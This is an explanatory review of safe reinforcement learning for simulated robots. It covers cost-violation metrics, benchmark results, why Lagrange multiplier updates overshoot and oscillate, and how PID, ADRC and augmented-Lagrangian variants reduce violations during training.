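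Excess cost measures how far a method exceeded the cost limit and counts cost below the limit as zero. This makes it a better test than total cost of whether an algorithm controls cost as intended. Total cost is the better guide to damage. Ray and colleagues reject ignoring cost below the limit because equal amounts of cost typically carry equal risk, wherever the limit is. A robot's fall, for example, costs the same to repair whether or not the designer budgeted for it.

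### Long stretches of danger

None of these measures shows whether unsafe steps come one at a time or in long stretches. A robot that brushes the edge of a hazardous area 25 times has the same cost as one that drives in and stays for 25 steps. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) therefore proposes a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC).

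EMCC is calculated from the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode, divided by the episode's length. The largest of these fractions in each batch of episodes is kept, and these maximums are averaged within a single third of training, so that safe behavior late in training doesn't hide unsafe behavior early on. The main results average only the worst 10% of batches. An EMCC of 0.8 there means that the worst episode in each of those batches had, on average, an unsafe run lasting about 80% of its length.

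The experiments covered TRPO-Lagrangian, CPO and three off-policy methods on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Each run lasted 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25, and the results are averages over three seeds. In the circle task, a robot earns reward for circling while staying inside a boundary. In the hopper task, a one-legged robot must respect a speed limit. The count of unsafe steps in the table is the cost rate times 10 million.

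| Task and method | Cost rate | Unsafe steps | EMCC, first third | EMCC, last third | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.17 | 1,700,000 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 74.7 |
| Circle, CPO | 0.05 | 500,000 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 13.2 |
| Goal, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.05 | 500,000 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 27.1 |
| Goal, CPO | 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 42.6 |
| Hopper, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.17 | 1,700,000 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 15.1 |
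| Hopper, CPO | 0.12 | 1,200,000 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 18.7 |

Eckel and colleagues conclude that on-policy methods take their greatest risks early in training, and the circle and hopper results fit this. On the hopper, both methods finished under the limit, but more than one training step in ten was unsafe, and the longest dangerous stretches early in training filled most of an episode. TRPO-Lagrangian on the goal task is an exception, since its EMCC rose slightly.

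Off-policy methods showed no clear trend and sometimes became more dangerous. SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to an off-policy algorithm, went from 0.61 to 0.97 on the hopper, and by the end the agent was over the speed limit almost the whole time in its worst episodes.

CPO had a lower cost rate than TRPO-Lagrangian in all three tasks and in four smaller tasks that Eckel and colleagues designed. This is the reverse of the Safety Gym ranking, but the goal task is weak evidence for CPO. Both methods earned negative returns there, so neither learned to reach the goals, whereas OmniSafe reports returns of about 20 for both on the same task. A robot that makes no progress through a hazardous room may meet few hazards. The circle task is better evidence, because CPO earned more reward than TRPO-Lagrangian with less than a third of the unsafe steps.

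The goal task also shows that a run can be safer overall than its final policy appears to be. CPO's cost rate of 0.01 over training corresponds to about 10 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, well under the limit, but its final policy averaged 42.6. That average comes from only 10 test episodes per seed, so a few bad episodes could account for it.

The cost rate can be misleading on the hopper task, where an episode ends early if the robot falls. A short episode with 25 unsafe steps meets the limit just as a long one does. If every episode lasted 150 steps, a policy that met the limit exactly would have a cost rate of 0.17. A high rate therefore doesn't prove a limit violation when episodes vary in length, although the robot does spend that share of its time in danger. Cost per episode can also be misleading, because falling early can keep it low. Early in training, TRPO-Lagrangian had a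 lower cost per episode on the hopper than one of the off-policy methods, but its episodes were much shorter and its EMCC was higher.

EMCC can mislead too. In three of the tasks that Eckel and colleagues designed, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC late in training because it always took the shortest route through the forbidden area, but its final cost was about 9, against a limit of 5. They recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve, which stays constant above the limit for such a policy.

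EMCC also misses frequent brief contact. A robot that touches a hazard on every second step has a longest run of one, even though half its steps are unsafe. The procedure Eckel and colleagues used probably also exaggerates the danger of on-policy methods relative to off-policy ones. They took the worst of 10 or 20 episodes in each batch for on-policy methods, but had only one episode per batch for off-policy methods. The worst of ten episodes will usually be worse than a single episode.

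### What current benchmarks report

Benchmarks since Safety Gym have differed in how much they emphasize harm during training. Gronauer deliberately disregards it and evaluates only whether the final policy meets the limit. This makes sense for the intended use, in which a robot learns in simulation and then transfers to hardware, but it doesn't measure how much harm would occur if the robot learned on the hardware itself.

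*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) also uses the cost rate and sets the limit at zero for every constrained method. The benchmark has 72 test suites and builds all of its methods on TRPO, so it includes CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian but not PPO-Lagrangian. CPO and the Lagrangian methods had difficulty reaching zero violations. On average across four representative suites, Lagrangian methods were the safest type, followed by CPO-type methods. CPO-type methods kept more of their reward but were less safe on complex robots, which matches the 2019 results. The summary scores divide each cost rate by TRPO's, as the Safety Gym study did with PPO's, so they don't show how many unsafe steps occurred.

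*CRAX* again mainly reports results for the final policy. Tomilin and colleagues trained eight methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, for 500 million steps and usually with ten seeds. They counted a method as safe on a task if its final policy averaged less than 25 over 128 test episodes. PPO-Lagrangian had the best record of the eight methods. It was safe in 23 of 24 cases and exceeded the limit by 0.3 in the other.

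Their appendix plots cumulative violation for four constrained methods, including PPO-Lagrangian but not CPO, on the easiest version of each task. In one task, a simulated humanoid must walk without breaking a speed limit. PPO-Lagrangian's final policy had a cost of 12, less than half the cost limit, but the method exceeded that limit during training, as did two of the other three. P3O, which raises a penalty when the policy is over the limit, had an average overshoot larger than the limit itself. FOCOPS never exceeded the limit, but it barely learned to walk, with a reward of 228 against PPO-Lagrangian's 2,443.

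All four methods clearly exceeded the limit in two navigation tasks, one involving pushing a block and the other circling. No method ever exceeded it in two other tasks, but those tasks are uninformative about safety because PPO also finished under the limit without any constraint.

A version of PPO-Lagrangian with smoother multiplier updates had less cumulative violation than the ordinary version in every task where either exceeded the limit. The two versions looked similar at the end of training, so comparing only their final policies would not have shown most of the difference.

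The length of these runs also makes the results hard to apply to hardware. The simulated humanoid acts every 0.015 seconds, so 500 million steps correspond to 87 days of continuous movement, which is longer than any laboratory would train a physical humanoid. The results help rank algorithms, but a short training run on a real robot might fall almost entirely within the early period, when violations are most common.

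Small samples add uncertainty to all of these counts. Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval for final scores extended about 40% either side of the mean with three seeds and 22% with five. The main Safety Gym scores are steadier because they average over 18 combinations, but Eckel and colleagues' results for individual tasks also rest on three seeds. On two of the *CRAX* tasks, three seeds agreed closely by chance, which made the interval misleadingly narrow.

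Two implementations of the same method can also violate the limit by different amounts. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian to make a four-legged robot walk under a speed limit, once in their own simulator and once with OmniSafe's code in Safety-Gymnasium. Both versions ended with a reward near 3,000 and a cost that oscillated around 25. Their own version overshot the limit less and reached its final reward in about 1 million steps, whereas the OmniSafe version took 1.9 million.

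## Why does the Lagrange multiplier overshoot and oscillate?

The oscillation that Tomilin and colleagues saw with both implementations of PPO-Lagrangian comes from how the method sets the Lagrange multiplier λ, the weight it gives to cost. The multiplier rises only after the robot has exceeded the cost limit and falls only after a period below it, and the policy needs time to adjust to each change.

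### One epoch of PPO-Lagrangian

A wheeled robot, for example, might have a limit *d* of 25 unsafe steps per episode. Spoor and colleagues ran OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian with an initial λ of 1, a multiplier learning rate η of 0.035, and epochs of 20,000 steps (20 episodes of 1,000 steps each).

The epoch begins with those 20 episodes under the current policy. The algorithm records every state, action, reward and cost, together with the probability that the policy gave to each action. It then averages the total cost of the 20 episodes to get an estimate, $\hat J_c$. Suppose the estimate is 35. The multiplier update is

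$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(\hat J_c-d)\big),$$

so λ rises by 0.035 × 10, from 1 to 1.35. An average of 15 would have lowered it to 0.65. Without the floor at zero, a long safe period could make λ negative, and the robot would then earn a bonus for danger.

Next, the algorithm changes the policy to increase

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho A_r,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A_r\big)-\lambda\,\rho A_c\Big],$$

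where $A_r$ and $A_c$ are the reward and cost advantages of a recorded action, and ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. PPO's clipping here sets in once a good action is 20% likelier than before. OmniSafe clips only the reward term. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, clip the cost term as well.

Suppose one recorded action is a shortcut past a hazard, with a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 1.2. At λ = 1.35, its mixed advantage is (2 − 1.35 × 1.2) ÷ 2.35, or about 0.16. Because this is positive, the update makes the shortcut more likely even though the robot is already over its cost limit. The mixed advantage turns negative only when λ passes 1.67, which takes another epoch at a similar cost.

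Finally, the algorithm fits its critics to the new data. Stooke and colleagues use separate critics for reward and cost because λ can change quickly. A single critic trained on reward minus λ times cost would be out of date every time λ changed.

### How a violation builds up

Training often starts with λ too low, because nobody knows the right value in advance. The right value, λ*, is the multiplier at which the best policy just meets the cost limit. In theory, it equals the extra return that the robot could earn if the designer allowed one more unit of cost. Spoor and colleagues trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight tasks and found that the best value depended on both the task and the cost limit. Even on a single task, the final cost varied widely between runs with the same multiplier. For a simulated runner with a limit of 400, ten runs with the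 multiplier chosen for that limit had an average final cost of 284 and a standard deviation of 428.

From its starting value, λ can climb only as excess cost accumulates. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, make this explicit by writing the multiplier as a running sum of past violations:

$$\lambda_k=\lambda_0+\eta\sum_{i<k}(\hat J_{c,i}-d),$$

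which holds as long as λ stays above the floor. To climb from $\lambda_0$ to λ*, the method therefore needs a total measured excess of at least (λ* − $\lambda_0$) ÷ η, however quickly the policy responds. If λ* is 2, $\lambda_0$ is 1.5 and η is 0.02, the total is 25 unsafe steps per episode, summed over epochs. With 20 episodes an epoch, the robot takes at least 500 unsafe steps beyond its budget before the price is right. If λ starts at 0, it takes at least 2,000.

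By the time λ reaches λ*, many updates have made dangerous actions more likely, and each new update can change the policy only a little. The cost therefore stays above the limit for several more epochs, and λ keeps rising past λ*. *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2023) reports that many policies violate the limit before the multiplier takes full effect, and that the multiplier gives the constraint too much weight once it has grown too high.

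An excessive λ makes the robot overcautious, and λ can take a long time to come down. Cost can't be negative, so λ falls by at most η*d* per epoch, which is 0.5 for η = 0.02 and *d* = 25. A single epoch with an average cost of 300 raises λ by 5.5, and undoing that takes at least 11 epochs, even if none of them has an unsafe step. Tight limits make the imbalance worse. If a walking robot is allowed to fall in 5% of its episodes, an epoch in which it falls every time raises λ by 19 times as much as an epoch without falls lowers it.

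λ keeps falling until the cost is back at the limit of 25, and it passes λ* on the way down. By then λ is too low and the policy is already shifting towards unsafe behaviour, so the cost rises above the limit again.

### A toy model of the oscillation

Two equations are enough to reproduce this cycle. Let *C* be the policy's expected cost per episode and measure time *t* in epochs:

$$\frac{dC}{dt}=-\alpha(\lambda-\lambda^*),\qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt}=\eta\,(C-d).$$

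The first equation describes the policy, whose cost falls when the price is above λ* and rises when the price is below it. The constant α sets how fast. The second is the multiplier update in continuous time. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\frac{d^2C}{dt^2}=-\alpha\eta\,(C-d),$$

which is the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring. The cost swings around the limit forever, with a period of $2\pi/\sqrt{\alpha\eta}$ epochs, and the largest distance from the limit is

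$$\sqrt{(C_0-d)^2+\frac{\alpha}{\eta}(\lambda_0-\lambda^*)^2}.$$

Suppose α = 2, η = 0.02, *d* = 25 and λ* = 2, and training starts with a cost of 35 and λ = 1.5. The cost then oscillates between 13.8 and 36.2 with a period of about 31 epochs.

| Epoch | Cost per episode | λ | State of the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.0 | 1.50 | price too low, cost rising |
| 2.3 | 36.2 | 2.00 | price correct, cost at its peak |
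| 10.2 | 25.0 | 3.12 | cost back at the limit, price at its peak |
| 18.0 | 13.8 | 2.00 | price correct again, cost at its lowest |
| 25.9 | 25.0 | 0.88 | cost at the limit, price at its lowest |
| 33.7 | 36.2 | 2.00 | second peak |

The Lagrange multiplier λ is at its correct value exactly when the cost is furthest from the limit. About 70% of the excess cost in the first violation occurs after λ reaches that value.

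Over a full cycle the cost averages exactly 25, the limit, yet the policy is over the limit half the time. This average doesn't depend on the details of the model, because whenever λ ends a cycle at the value where it began, without touching the floor, its rises and falls have cancelled out and the average measured cost must equal the limit. An oscillating run can therefore have the same cost rate as a steady one.

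### What the model leaves out

The toy model assumes that each increase in danger adds the same amount of reward. The policy therefore keeps moving towards more danger when the multiplier is below λ* and towards less when it is above, and no multiplier makes it settle at 25. Some tasks come close to this. Spoor and colleagues plotted the best return against cost for a robot button-pressing task, and the slope was fairly constant.

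More often, additional danger brings less and less reward, and this damps the oscillation. Suppose that the extra return from one more unsafe step falls by 0.05 for each unit of cost. The first equation then gains a term that pulls the cost back towards the limit:

$$\frac{dC}{dt}=-\alpha(\lambda-\lambda^*)-0.1\,(C-d).$$

With the other numbers unchanged, the cost starts at 35, falls to 20.6 after about 16 epochs and peaks again at 27.0. Each peak exceeds the limit by a fifth as much as the one before.

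The model also treats the policy and multiplier updates as continuous, but the algorithm makes them one after the other, and their order matters. OmniSafe's explanation places the multiplier update after the policy updates, but its list of function calls places it first. In an epoch-by-epoch version of the undamped model, updating λ first keeps the oscillation at a steady size. Updating the policy first makes the policy use a λ that is one epoch older, and the oscillation grows by about 2% per epoch, nearly doubling every cycle until λ hits the floor.

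The model's other simplifications affect its numerical results more than the mechanism it describes. In real training, cost estimates are noisy, clipping limits how fast the policy can change, and dividing by 1 + λ weakens the effect of each further increase in λ. The model also keeps λ* constant, although λ* changes as the robot learns.

### The multiplier as a controller

The spring comparison is older than deep reinforcement learning. Platt and Barr (1987), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, studied neural networks that minimize one quantity while keeping another at a fixed value. Their method moves the network's state downhill and raises or lowers a multiplier according to the constraint error. Together, the two equations describe a damped mass, with damping that comes from the curvature of the objective and the constraint. If the damping is positive throughout and the state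 stays bounded, the system settles at a solution that meets the constraint. They proved that this always happens when the objective is quadratic and the constraint is piecewise linear. In a signal-decoding task, the objective was linear and so had no curvature, as in the toy model. The basic method oscillated without damping and settled only after they added a penalty term.

Stooke and colleagues connected this analysis to constrained reinforcement learning by treating the multiplier as a controller, a device that adjusts an input to hold a measurement at a target. The standard update is a pure integral controller because its output is the sum of past errors. If a cruise control worked this way and the car slowed down on a hill, the throttle would open a little more every second that the car was below the target speed. When the car reached the target, the throttle would still be open further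 than needed to hold that speed, so the car would overshoot.

Integral control leaves no permanent error, because the multiplier can't stay constant above zero unless the cost equals the limit. Stooke and colleagues keep an integral term in their improved controller for this reason. The drawback is delay, since in a smooth oscillation a running sum lags a quarter of a cycle behind the error, or about 8 epochs in the toy model.

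In a training run where a four-legged robot pressed buttons under a cost limit of 200, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. The standard update also produced oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most of the Safety Gym environments. These runs support the integral-control explanation better than a final cost above the limit would, because fewer faults would produce this lag.

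### Why convergence proofs need a slow multiplier

The standard proofs that Lagrangian methods converge require the multiplier to learn slowly, even though overshoot seems to call for a faster one. *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained Markov decision processes* (Borkar, 2005) analyses a constrained learner using multiscale stochastic approximation, a theory of algorithms whose parts learn at different speeds. In it, the policy and its critic learn faster than the multiplier.

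Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, express the requirement through step sizes. If $\eta_1(k)$ is the multiplier's step size at update *k* and $\eta_2(k)$ is the policy's, then

$$\sum_k\eta_1(k)=\sum_k\eta_2(k)=\infty,\qquad \sum_k\big(\eta_1(k)^2+\eta_2(k)^2\big)<\infty,\qquad \frac{\eta_1(k)}{\eta_2(k)}\to 0.$$

The first condition lets the policy and the multiplier move as far as they need to. The second makes the steps shrink quickly enough for noise to average out. The third, the two-timescale requirement, makes the ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's go to zero. Step sizes of $1/k$ for the multiplier and $1/k^{0.6}$ for the policy satisfy all three.

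The third condition removes the delay that causes oscillation. λ stays practically constant while the policy adapts, and each update to λ is based on a policy that has finished adapting to its current value. Under some further assumptions, including that every local minimum of the cost meets the limit, Tessler and colleagues prove that the process converges to a policy within the limit.

The proof does not limit how much harm occurs during training. While λ is still climbing towards λ*, a policy that has fully adapted to it exceeds the limit. The damped version of the toy model shows a trade-off between oscillation and total violations. With η = 0.02 the cost oscillates, and the robot takes about 1,600 unsafe steps beyond its budget, counting only the epochs over the limit and assuming 20 episodes per epoch. With η = 0.001 the cost falls smoothly from 35 towards 25 but stays above the limit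 throughout, for a total of 10,000 excess unsafe steps.

λ rises even more slowly if its learning rate shrinks as the proof requires. Suppose a policy stays 10 unsafe steps over the limit while λ has to rise from 0 to 2. This takes 10 epochs with a constant learning rate of 0.02, but more than 12,000 with a learning rate of 0.02 ÷ *k* at epoch *k*.

People usually keep the multiplier's learning rate constant, as Achiam and colleagues did in their comparison with CPO. The theorem's proof therefore does not cover even the final policy of such runs. Stooke and colleagues suggest that further analysis of constrained learning as a control problem might relax the requirement that the multiplier change slowly.

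### Choosing the starting value and the learning rate

A high starting value for λ puts safety first. Achiam and colleagues started λ at 1,000 in two tasks with a simple simulated robot. The runs met the limit, but the return could drop substantially. With η = 0.02 and a limit of 25, λ would need at least 2,000 epochs to fall from 1,000 to 0.

Starting λ moderately high can merely postpone the violation. In the undamped toy model, starting λ at 4 brings the cost down from 35 to 2.6, but the cost then climbs to about 45, higher than the 36.2 it reaches when λ starts at 1.5. Even the ideal starting value of 2 doesn't prevent oscillation, because the cost still starts 10 above the limit. Stooke and colleagues note that in real training, too, λ can drift away from its ideal value after a lucky start, because each update only partly optimizes the policy.

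Changing the learning rate also involves a trade-off. In the toy model, reducing η from 0.02 to 0.002 lengthens the cycle to 99 epochs and widens the oscillation to between 6 and 44. Raising η to 0.2 shortens the cycle to about 10 epochs, and the floor at zero narrows the oscillation to between 19 and 31 after the first cycle. Stooke and colleagues found the same pattern in a task with a limit of 50 in which a four-legged robot walks to a goal. As they raised the learning rate, the oscillations became shorter and smaller and eventually disappeared.

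The robot's return also fell at the highest learning rates. In the button task, a learning rate of 0.1 made λ swing between extremes during the first 500 updates, which left the robot little chance to learn the task steadily. Noise in the cost estimates may explain part of this. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 40, an average over 20 episodes is typically off by about 9. That error randomly shifts λ by about 0.3 at a learning rate of 0.035, and by about 3 at a rate ten times higher.

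OmniSafe warns that a large initial multiplier or learning rate can lead to low reward, and that small values can lead to violations. No single setting works for every task, partly because the multiplier λ is measured in units of reward per unit of cost. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the optimal multiplier λ* also becomes 10 times larger, and a multiplier that starts at 0 with the same learning rate must accumulate 10 times as much excess cost to reach it.

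Learning rates also don't transfer reliably between implementations. OmniSafe's documented formula changes λ in proportion to how far the cost exceeds the limit, but its code updates λ with an optimizer. With Adam, which rescales its steps, the first change would equal the learning rate whether the cost was 35 or 300.

### New skills late in training

Even a well-tuned multiplier can fail when the robot learns something new. A robot that can barely move gains little from a dangerous route, so a low λ is enough to keep it within the limit. Once it learns to run, the same route brings much more reward and λ* jumps. λ then lags behind until enough excess cost accumulates to raise it. Achiam and colleagues give this as a reason why a high starting value isn't an adequate solution. λ may have come down by the time the new skill appears, as happened when their simulated ant learned to run at around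 iteration 350.

In the undamped toy model, suppose the cost has settled at 25 with λ = 2 when a new skill doubles λ* to 4. The cost then rises to 45 within about 8 epochs. With η = 0.002, it would rise to 88 over 25 epochs. The shrinking step sizes that the proofs require would be worse. By epoch 350, a learning rate of 0.02 ÷ *k* would raise λ by less than 0.001 per epoch when the policy is 10 unsafe steps over the limit, so the violation could last for thousands of epochs.

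## How much do faster or smoother multiplier updates help?

The ordinary update reacts late because it makes λ a running sum of past errors. In 2020, Stooke and colleagues kept that sum and added two terms that react sooner. The result is a PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms, which engineers use in devices as ordinary as ovens. After each epoch the algorithm computes the error $e_k=\hat J_{c,k}-d$ and sets

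$$\lambda_k=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,e_k+I_k+K_D\max(0,\,\hat J_{c,k}-\hat J_{c,k-1})\big),\qquad I_k=\max(0,\,I_{k-1}+K_I\,e_k).$$

With $K_P=K_D=0$, only the integral term $I_k$ remains, which is the old update. If the limit is 25, $K_I$ is 0.02 and the integral is 1.5, the old update raises λ to 1.7 after an epoch with a cost of 35.

The proportional term depends only on the current error. With $K_P=0.2$, it immediately raises λ by 2, to 3.7, and the increase disappears as soon as the cost is back at 25. The penalty is high while the robot is over the limit, but λ doesn't build up an excess that takes many epochs to undo.

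The derivative term adds to λ when the cost rises, even if the cost is still below the limit. If the cost jumps from 10 to 20 and $K_D$ is 0.5, the term adds 5 to λ. When the cost falls, the term is zero, so it never subtracts from λ.

### The toy model with a proportional term

Adding the proportional term to the toy model of the previous section changes its equation to

$$\frac{d^2C}{dt^2}=-\alpha K_P\frac{dC}{dt}-\alpha\eta\,(C-d).$$

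The new proportional term acts like friction on the spring. The oscillation disappears when $K_P$ reaches $2\sqrt{\eta/\alpha}$, which is 0.2 for the earlier values of α = 2 and η = 0.02. Without the proportional term, the cost oscillated between 13.8 and 36.2 indefinitely. With it, and from the same start (a cost of 35 and an integral of 1.5), the cost falls immediately, comes within one step of the limit after about six epochs, dips less than half a step below it and then settles at the limit. With 20 episodes per epoch, this reduces the first violation from about 1,600 unsafe steps over the budget to about 540.

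No choice of $K_P$ or $K_D$ could bring that figure below 500, the same minimum as for the old update. Once the cost has settled at the limit, the proportional and derivative terms are zero, so the integral alone has to equal λ*. The integral still climbs only when the robot exceeds the limit. A larger $K_I$ or a higher starting value would lower the minimum, but with the side effects described in the previous section.

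The proportional term also passes measurement noise straight into λ. If the average over 20 episodes is typically off by 9, a gain of 0.2 moves λ up or down by about 1.8 each epoch, which is nearly as much as λ*. Implementations therefore smooth the error first. Zhang et al. and Spoor et al. both list a smoothing factor of 0.95, which delays the proportional response by about 19 epochs. In the toy model, that delay brings the swings back, and they shrink by only about a fifth per cycle.

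### How PID updates performed

Stooke and colleagues reported a new state of the art on Safety Gym with their PID method. It reduced the swings that the ordinary update produced there and was less sensitive to its settings.

Later groups that used PID as a baseline had mixed results. On a Safety Gym task in which the Point robot drives to goals, Dai and colleagues measured a final return of 11.3 for PID and 16.2 for the ordinary Lagrangian method, and both kept cost under the limit of 25. On a speed-limited ant, PID did slightly better, and they credit it with shortening the lag between cost and multiplier. They also call its three gains sensitive and slow to tune. Researchers promoting a rival method have less reason to tune a baseline well, so these comparisons probably understate what PID can do.

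### Cancelling disturbances

Zhang and colleagues borrow a newer controller, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). It treats everything that moves the cost other than λ, such as new skills, noise and changes in the policy, as one unknown disturbance *f*. Their simplified model of training is

$$\frac{d^2C}{dt^2}=f-\lambda.$$

An observer continually estimates the disturbance *f* from recent costs, and the controller adds this estimate to λ to cancel *f*. The gain $\omega_o$ sets how quickly the estimate catches up with *f*.

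Substituting the observer into the controller again gives a PID formula, but one whose gains depend on one another. For example, the integral gain is $\omega_o k_{ap}$, where $k_{ap}$ is the controller's proportional setting. Zhang and colleagues prove that both the ordinary update and PID are special cases of ADRC, which adds an automatic choice of $\omega_o$ and a moving target.

The algorithm chooses $\omega_o$ by measuring how sharply the cost has been changing. With the default settings, a measured sensitivity of 0.2 requires $\omega_o$ to be at least 10. This makes the integral gain 1, compared with 0.01 for the PID baseline in the same experiments. Some of ADRC's advantage may therefore come from a much higher integral gain, which PID could also use.

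The moving target starts at the robot's current cost and slides down to the limit. If the cost starts level, the target is

$$r(t)=d+(C_0-d)(1+c_r t)\,e^{-c_r t}.$$

For a robot that starts at a cost of 125 with a limit of 25 and $c_r=0.1$ per epoch, the target is 99 after 10 epochs, 45 after 30 and 29 after 50. Zhang and colleagues lower the target gradually because forcing the cost down at once makes λ jump and overshoot. But with 20 episodes per epoch, a robot that followed this schedule exactly would take 40,000 unsafe steps beyond its budget.

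The table gives their results for PPO with default settings, averaged over five seeds and the whole of training, with a limit of 25.

| Task | Episodes over the limit: ordinary / PID / ADRC | Average cost: ordinary / PID / ADRC |
|---|---|---|
| Car, buttons | 90% / 85% / 50% | 84 / 69 / 34 |
| Car, circle | 47% / 53% / 21% | 34 / 31 / 19 |
| Racecar, goals | 81% / 72% / 47% | 54 / 49 / 30 |
| Racecar, pushing | 58% / 71% / 47% | 36 / 50 / 29 |

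PID reduced the share of episodes over the limit in two tasks and increased it in the other two. ADRC had the lowest share in all four, with 33% to 60% fewer episodes over the limit than PID. ADRC's average cost was still above 25 in three of the tasks, so its policies must have exceeded the limit for a good part of training.

The abstract claims larger improvements, with violation rates lower by up to 74%, violations smaller by 89% and average costs lower by 67%. Those figures match a comparison with PID at a single tuned setting on the racecar goal task. An appendix table lists the same ADRC figures under a different algorithm and task. For the racecar goal task, it lists 23.8% of episodes over the limit for ADRC and 79.3% for PID, which would still be a 70% reduction.

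On that task, removing either the moving target or the automatic gain from ADRC raised the share of episodes over the limit from 33% to 54% in one case and 65% in the other. The paper's two tables are inconsistent about which removal produced which figure. Both versions still did better than PID.

Reward sometimes fell as safety improved. On a speed-limited hopper, ADRC with TRPO cut the share of episodes over the limit from 39% to 1%, but it also lowered the average reward from 1,448 to 1,081. All of these experiments were in simulation, and Zhang and colleagues leave tests on physical robots to future work.

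### Penalties that grow with the violation

Augmented Lagrangian methods keep the multiplier and add a penalty proportional to the square of the violation. A squared penalty has a slope that grows with the violation, so each extra unsafe step costs more the further the robot is over the limit. In Augmented PPO (APPO), which Dai and colleagues introduced, the price of one more unit of cost is

$$\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\sigma\,(J_c-d)\big),$$

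where σ is the penalty factor. This is a proportional term plus an integral term, as in PID. The difference is that PID fixes the price for a whole epoch, whereas APPO's price changes within the policy update as the predicted cost changes.

The weight on the cost becomes positive before the cost reaches the limit. With λ = 1, σ = 0.1 and a limit of 25, the weight is zero up to a cost of 15, 1 at the limit and 2 at a cost of 35. Dai and colleagues argue that this margin gives the penalty time to "warm up" before an update breaks the limit. But the margin is λ/σ wide, so there is none when λ is zero, as it may well be early in training.

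They also show that near the best policy the remaining violation is about (λ* − λ)/σ. If λ is 0.5 too low, the cost ends up 5 over the limit with σ = 0.1 and 0.5 over with σ = 1. The algorithm increases σ whenever the violation is larger than 1/σ. A finite σ is enough for the penalized problem to have the same solution as the original, while some older penalty methods need an infinite one.

Dai and colleagues tested APPO on eight simulated tasks, with two robots in each of four scenarios: running under a speed limit, circling, reaching goals and pressing buttons. APPO and the ordinary Lagrangian method both had average final costs within the limit on all eight. APPO's return was higher on seven tasks, including the Point goal task (23.6 versus 16.2), and equal on the other. The uncertainty was large, though. On the hardest button task, APPO's final cost was 23.9 with a 95% confidence interval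 of ±52.3. Its training curves look smoother than those of the Lagrangian methods, but the paper doesn't count violations during training.

*PPO-EAL* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the squared penalty only above the limit, so it has no early margin. It updates λ once per epoch, whereas APPO updates it inside the training loop. Its penalty factor equals the multiplier's learning rate, which in the toy model would give a proportional gain of 0.02, a tenth of the gain needed to stop the oscillation. On a simulated quadruped, runs with a penalty factor 50 or 100 times larger broke at least one safety limit, perhaps because a large penalty amplifies noise in the cost estimate.

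Most of the damping probably comes from an optional term that Ding and colleagues call momentum, which adds $k_d$ times the latest change in cost to λ each epoch. They describe it as a derivative-type correction, but it works as another proportional term because its contributions add up over epochs to $k_d$ times the difference between the current cost and the first measured cost, as long as λ stays above zero.

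Ding and colleagues tested the method in simulation on two balancing tasks, a robot-arm task and a task with the quadruped. Cost was 1 on any step in which a quantity such as joint speed passed a threshold, and the limit capped the share of such steps. They scored the last 100 of 3,000 training iterations. By their scoring, PPO-Lagrangian also met every limit, so the main difference was reward. With momentum, the new method earned 33.7 on the arm task against 18.7 for PPO-Lagrangian, but only 27.6 against 27.1 on the quadruped.

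Those quadruped figures come from one random seed. When Ding and colleagues repeated the training with five seeds, the method clearly met all three limits in one of the five runs without momentum and in two of the five with it. The seed used for the main results was among the successful ones in both cases. Averaged over the five seeds, momentum halved the share of steps with excessive joint torque from 0.0084% to 0.0042%, which is below the limit of 0.005%.

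They also trained a robot arm in simulation to fit a gear onto a shaft, then ran the policy on a physical arm without further training. The constraint allowed contact forces above 15 newtons on at most 0.2% of steps. In 20 physical trials of each policy, the constrained policy succeeded in 80% and plain PPO in 30%. The average peak force in successful trials was 53 newtons for PPO, 29 for the constrained policy and 22 for the constrained policy with momentum, so even the constrained policies typically peaked well above 15 newtons. The experiment didn't measure how much force the arm would have applied while learning on the hardware.

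### A comparison over 2,480 runs

Spoor and colleagues, who were not proposing a new update rule, compared three ways of setting the multiplier in PPO: a fixed value chosen from the 25 they tried, the ordinary gradient update, and PID. They used four navigation tasks and four speed-limit tasks, each with two cost limits and ten seeds, and trained for 35 million steps per run. The study totaled 2,480 runs, including those with fixed values.

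No method was best in every case. The gradient update kept the average final cost within the limit in 12 of the 16 combinations of task and limit, while PID and the fixed multiplier each did so in 9. The gradient update's four misses were all small, at most 2.75 over a limit of 25. The next table gives the final return on the navigation tasks, with the final cost in brackets.

| Task | Gradient, limit 10 | PID, limit 10 | Gradient, limit 25 | PID, limit 25 |
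|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 42.4 (9.6) | 41.3 (4.1) | 41.8 (19.9) | 46.1 (23.4) |
| Goal | 6.6 (9.1) | 22.3 (27.5) | 22.8 (25.5) | 24.7 (30.8) |
| Button | 0.5 (7.8) | 3.8 (15.6) | 5.6 (26.7) | 5.4 (24.9) |
| Push | 0.6 (8.9) | 2.0 (10.7) | 4.4 (25.4) | 5.5 (20.4) |

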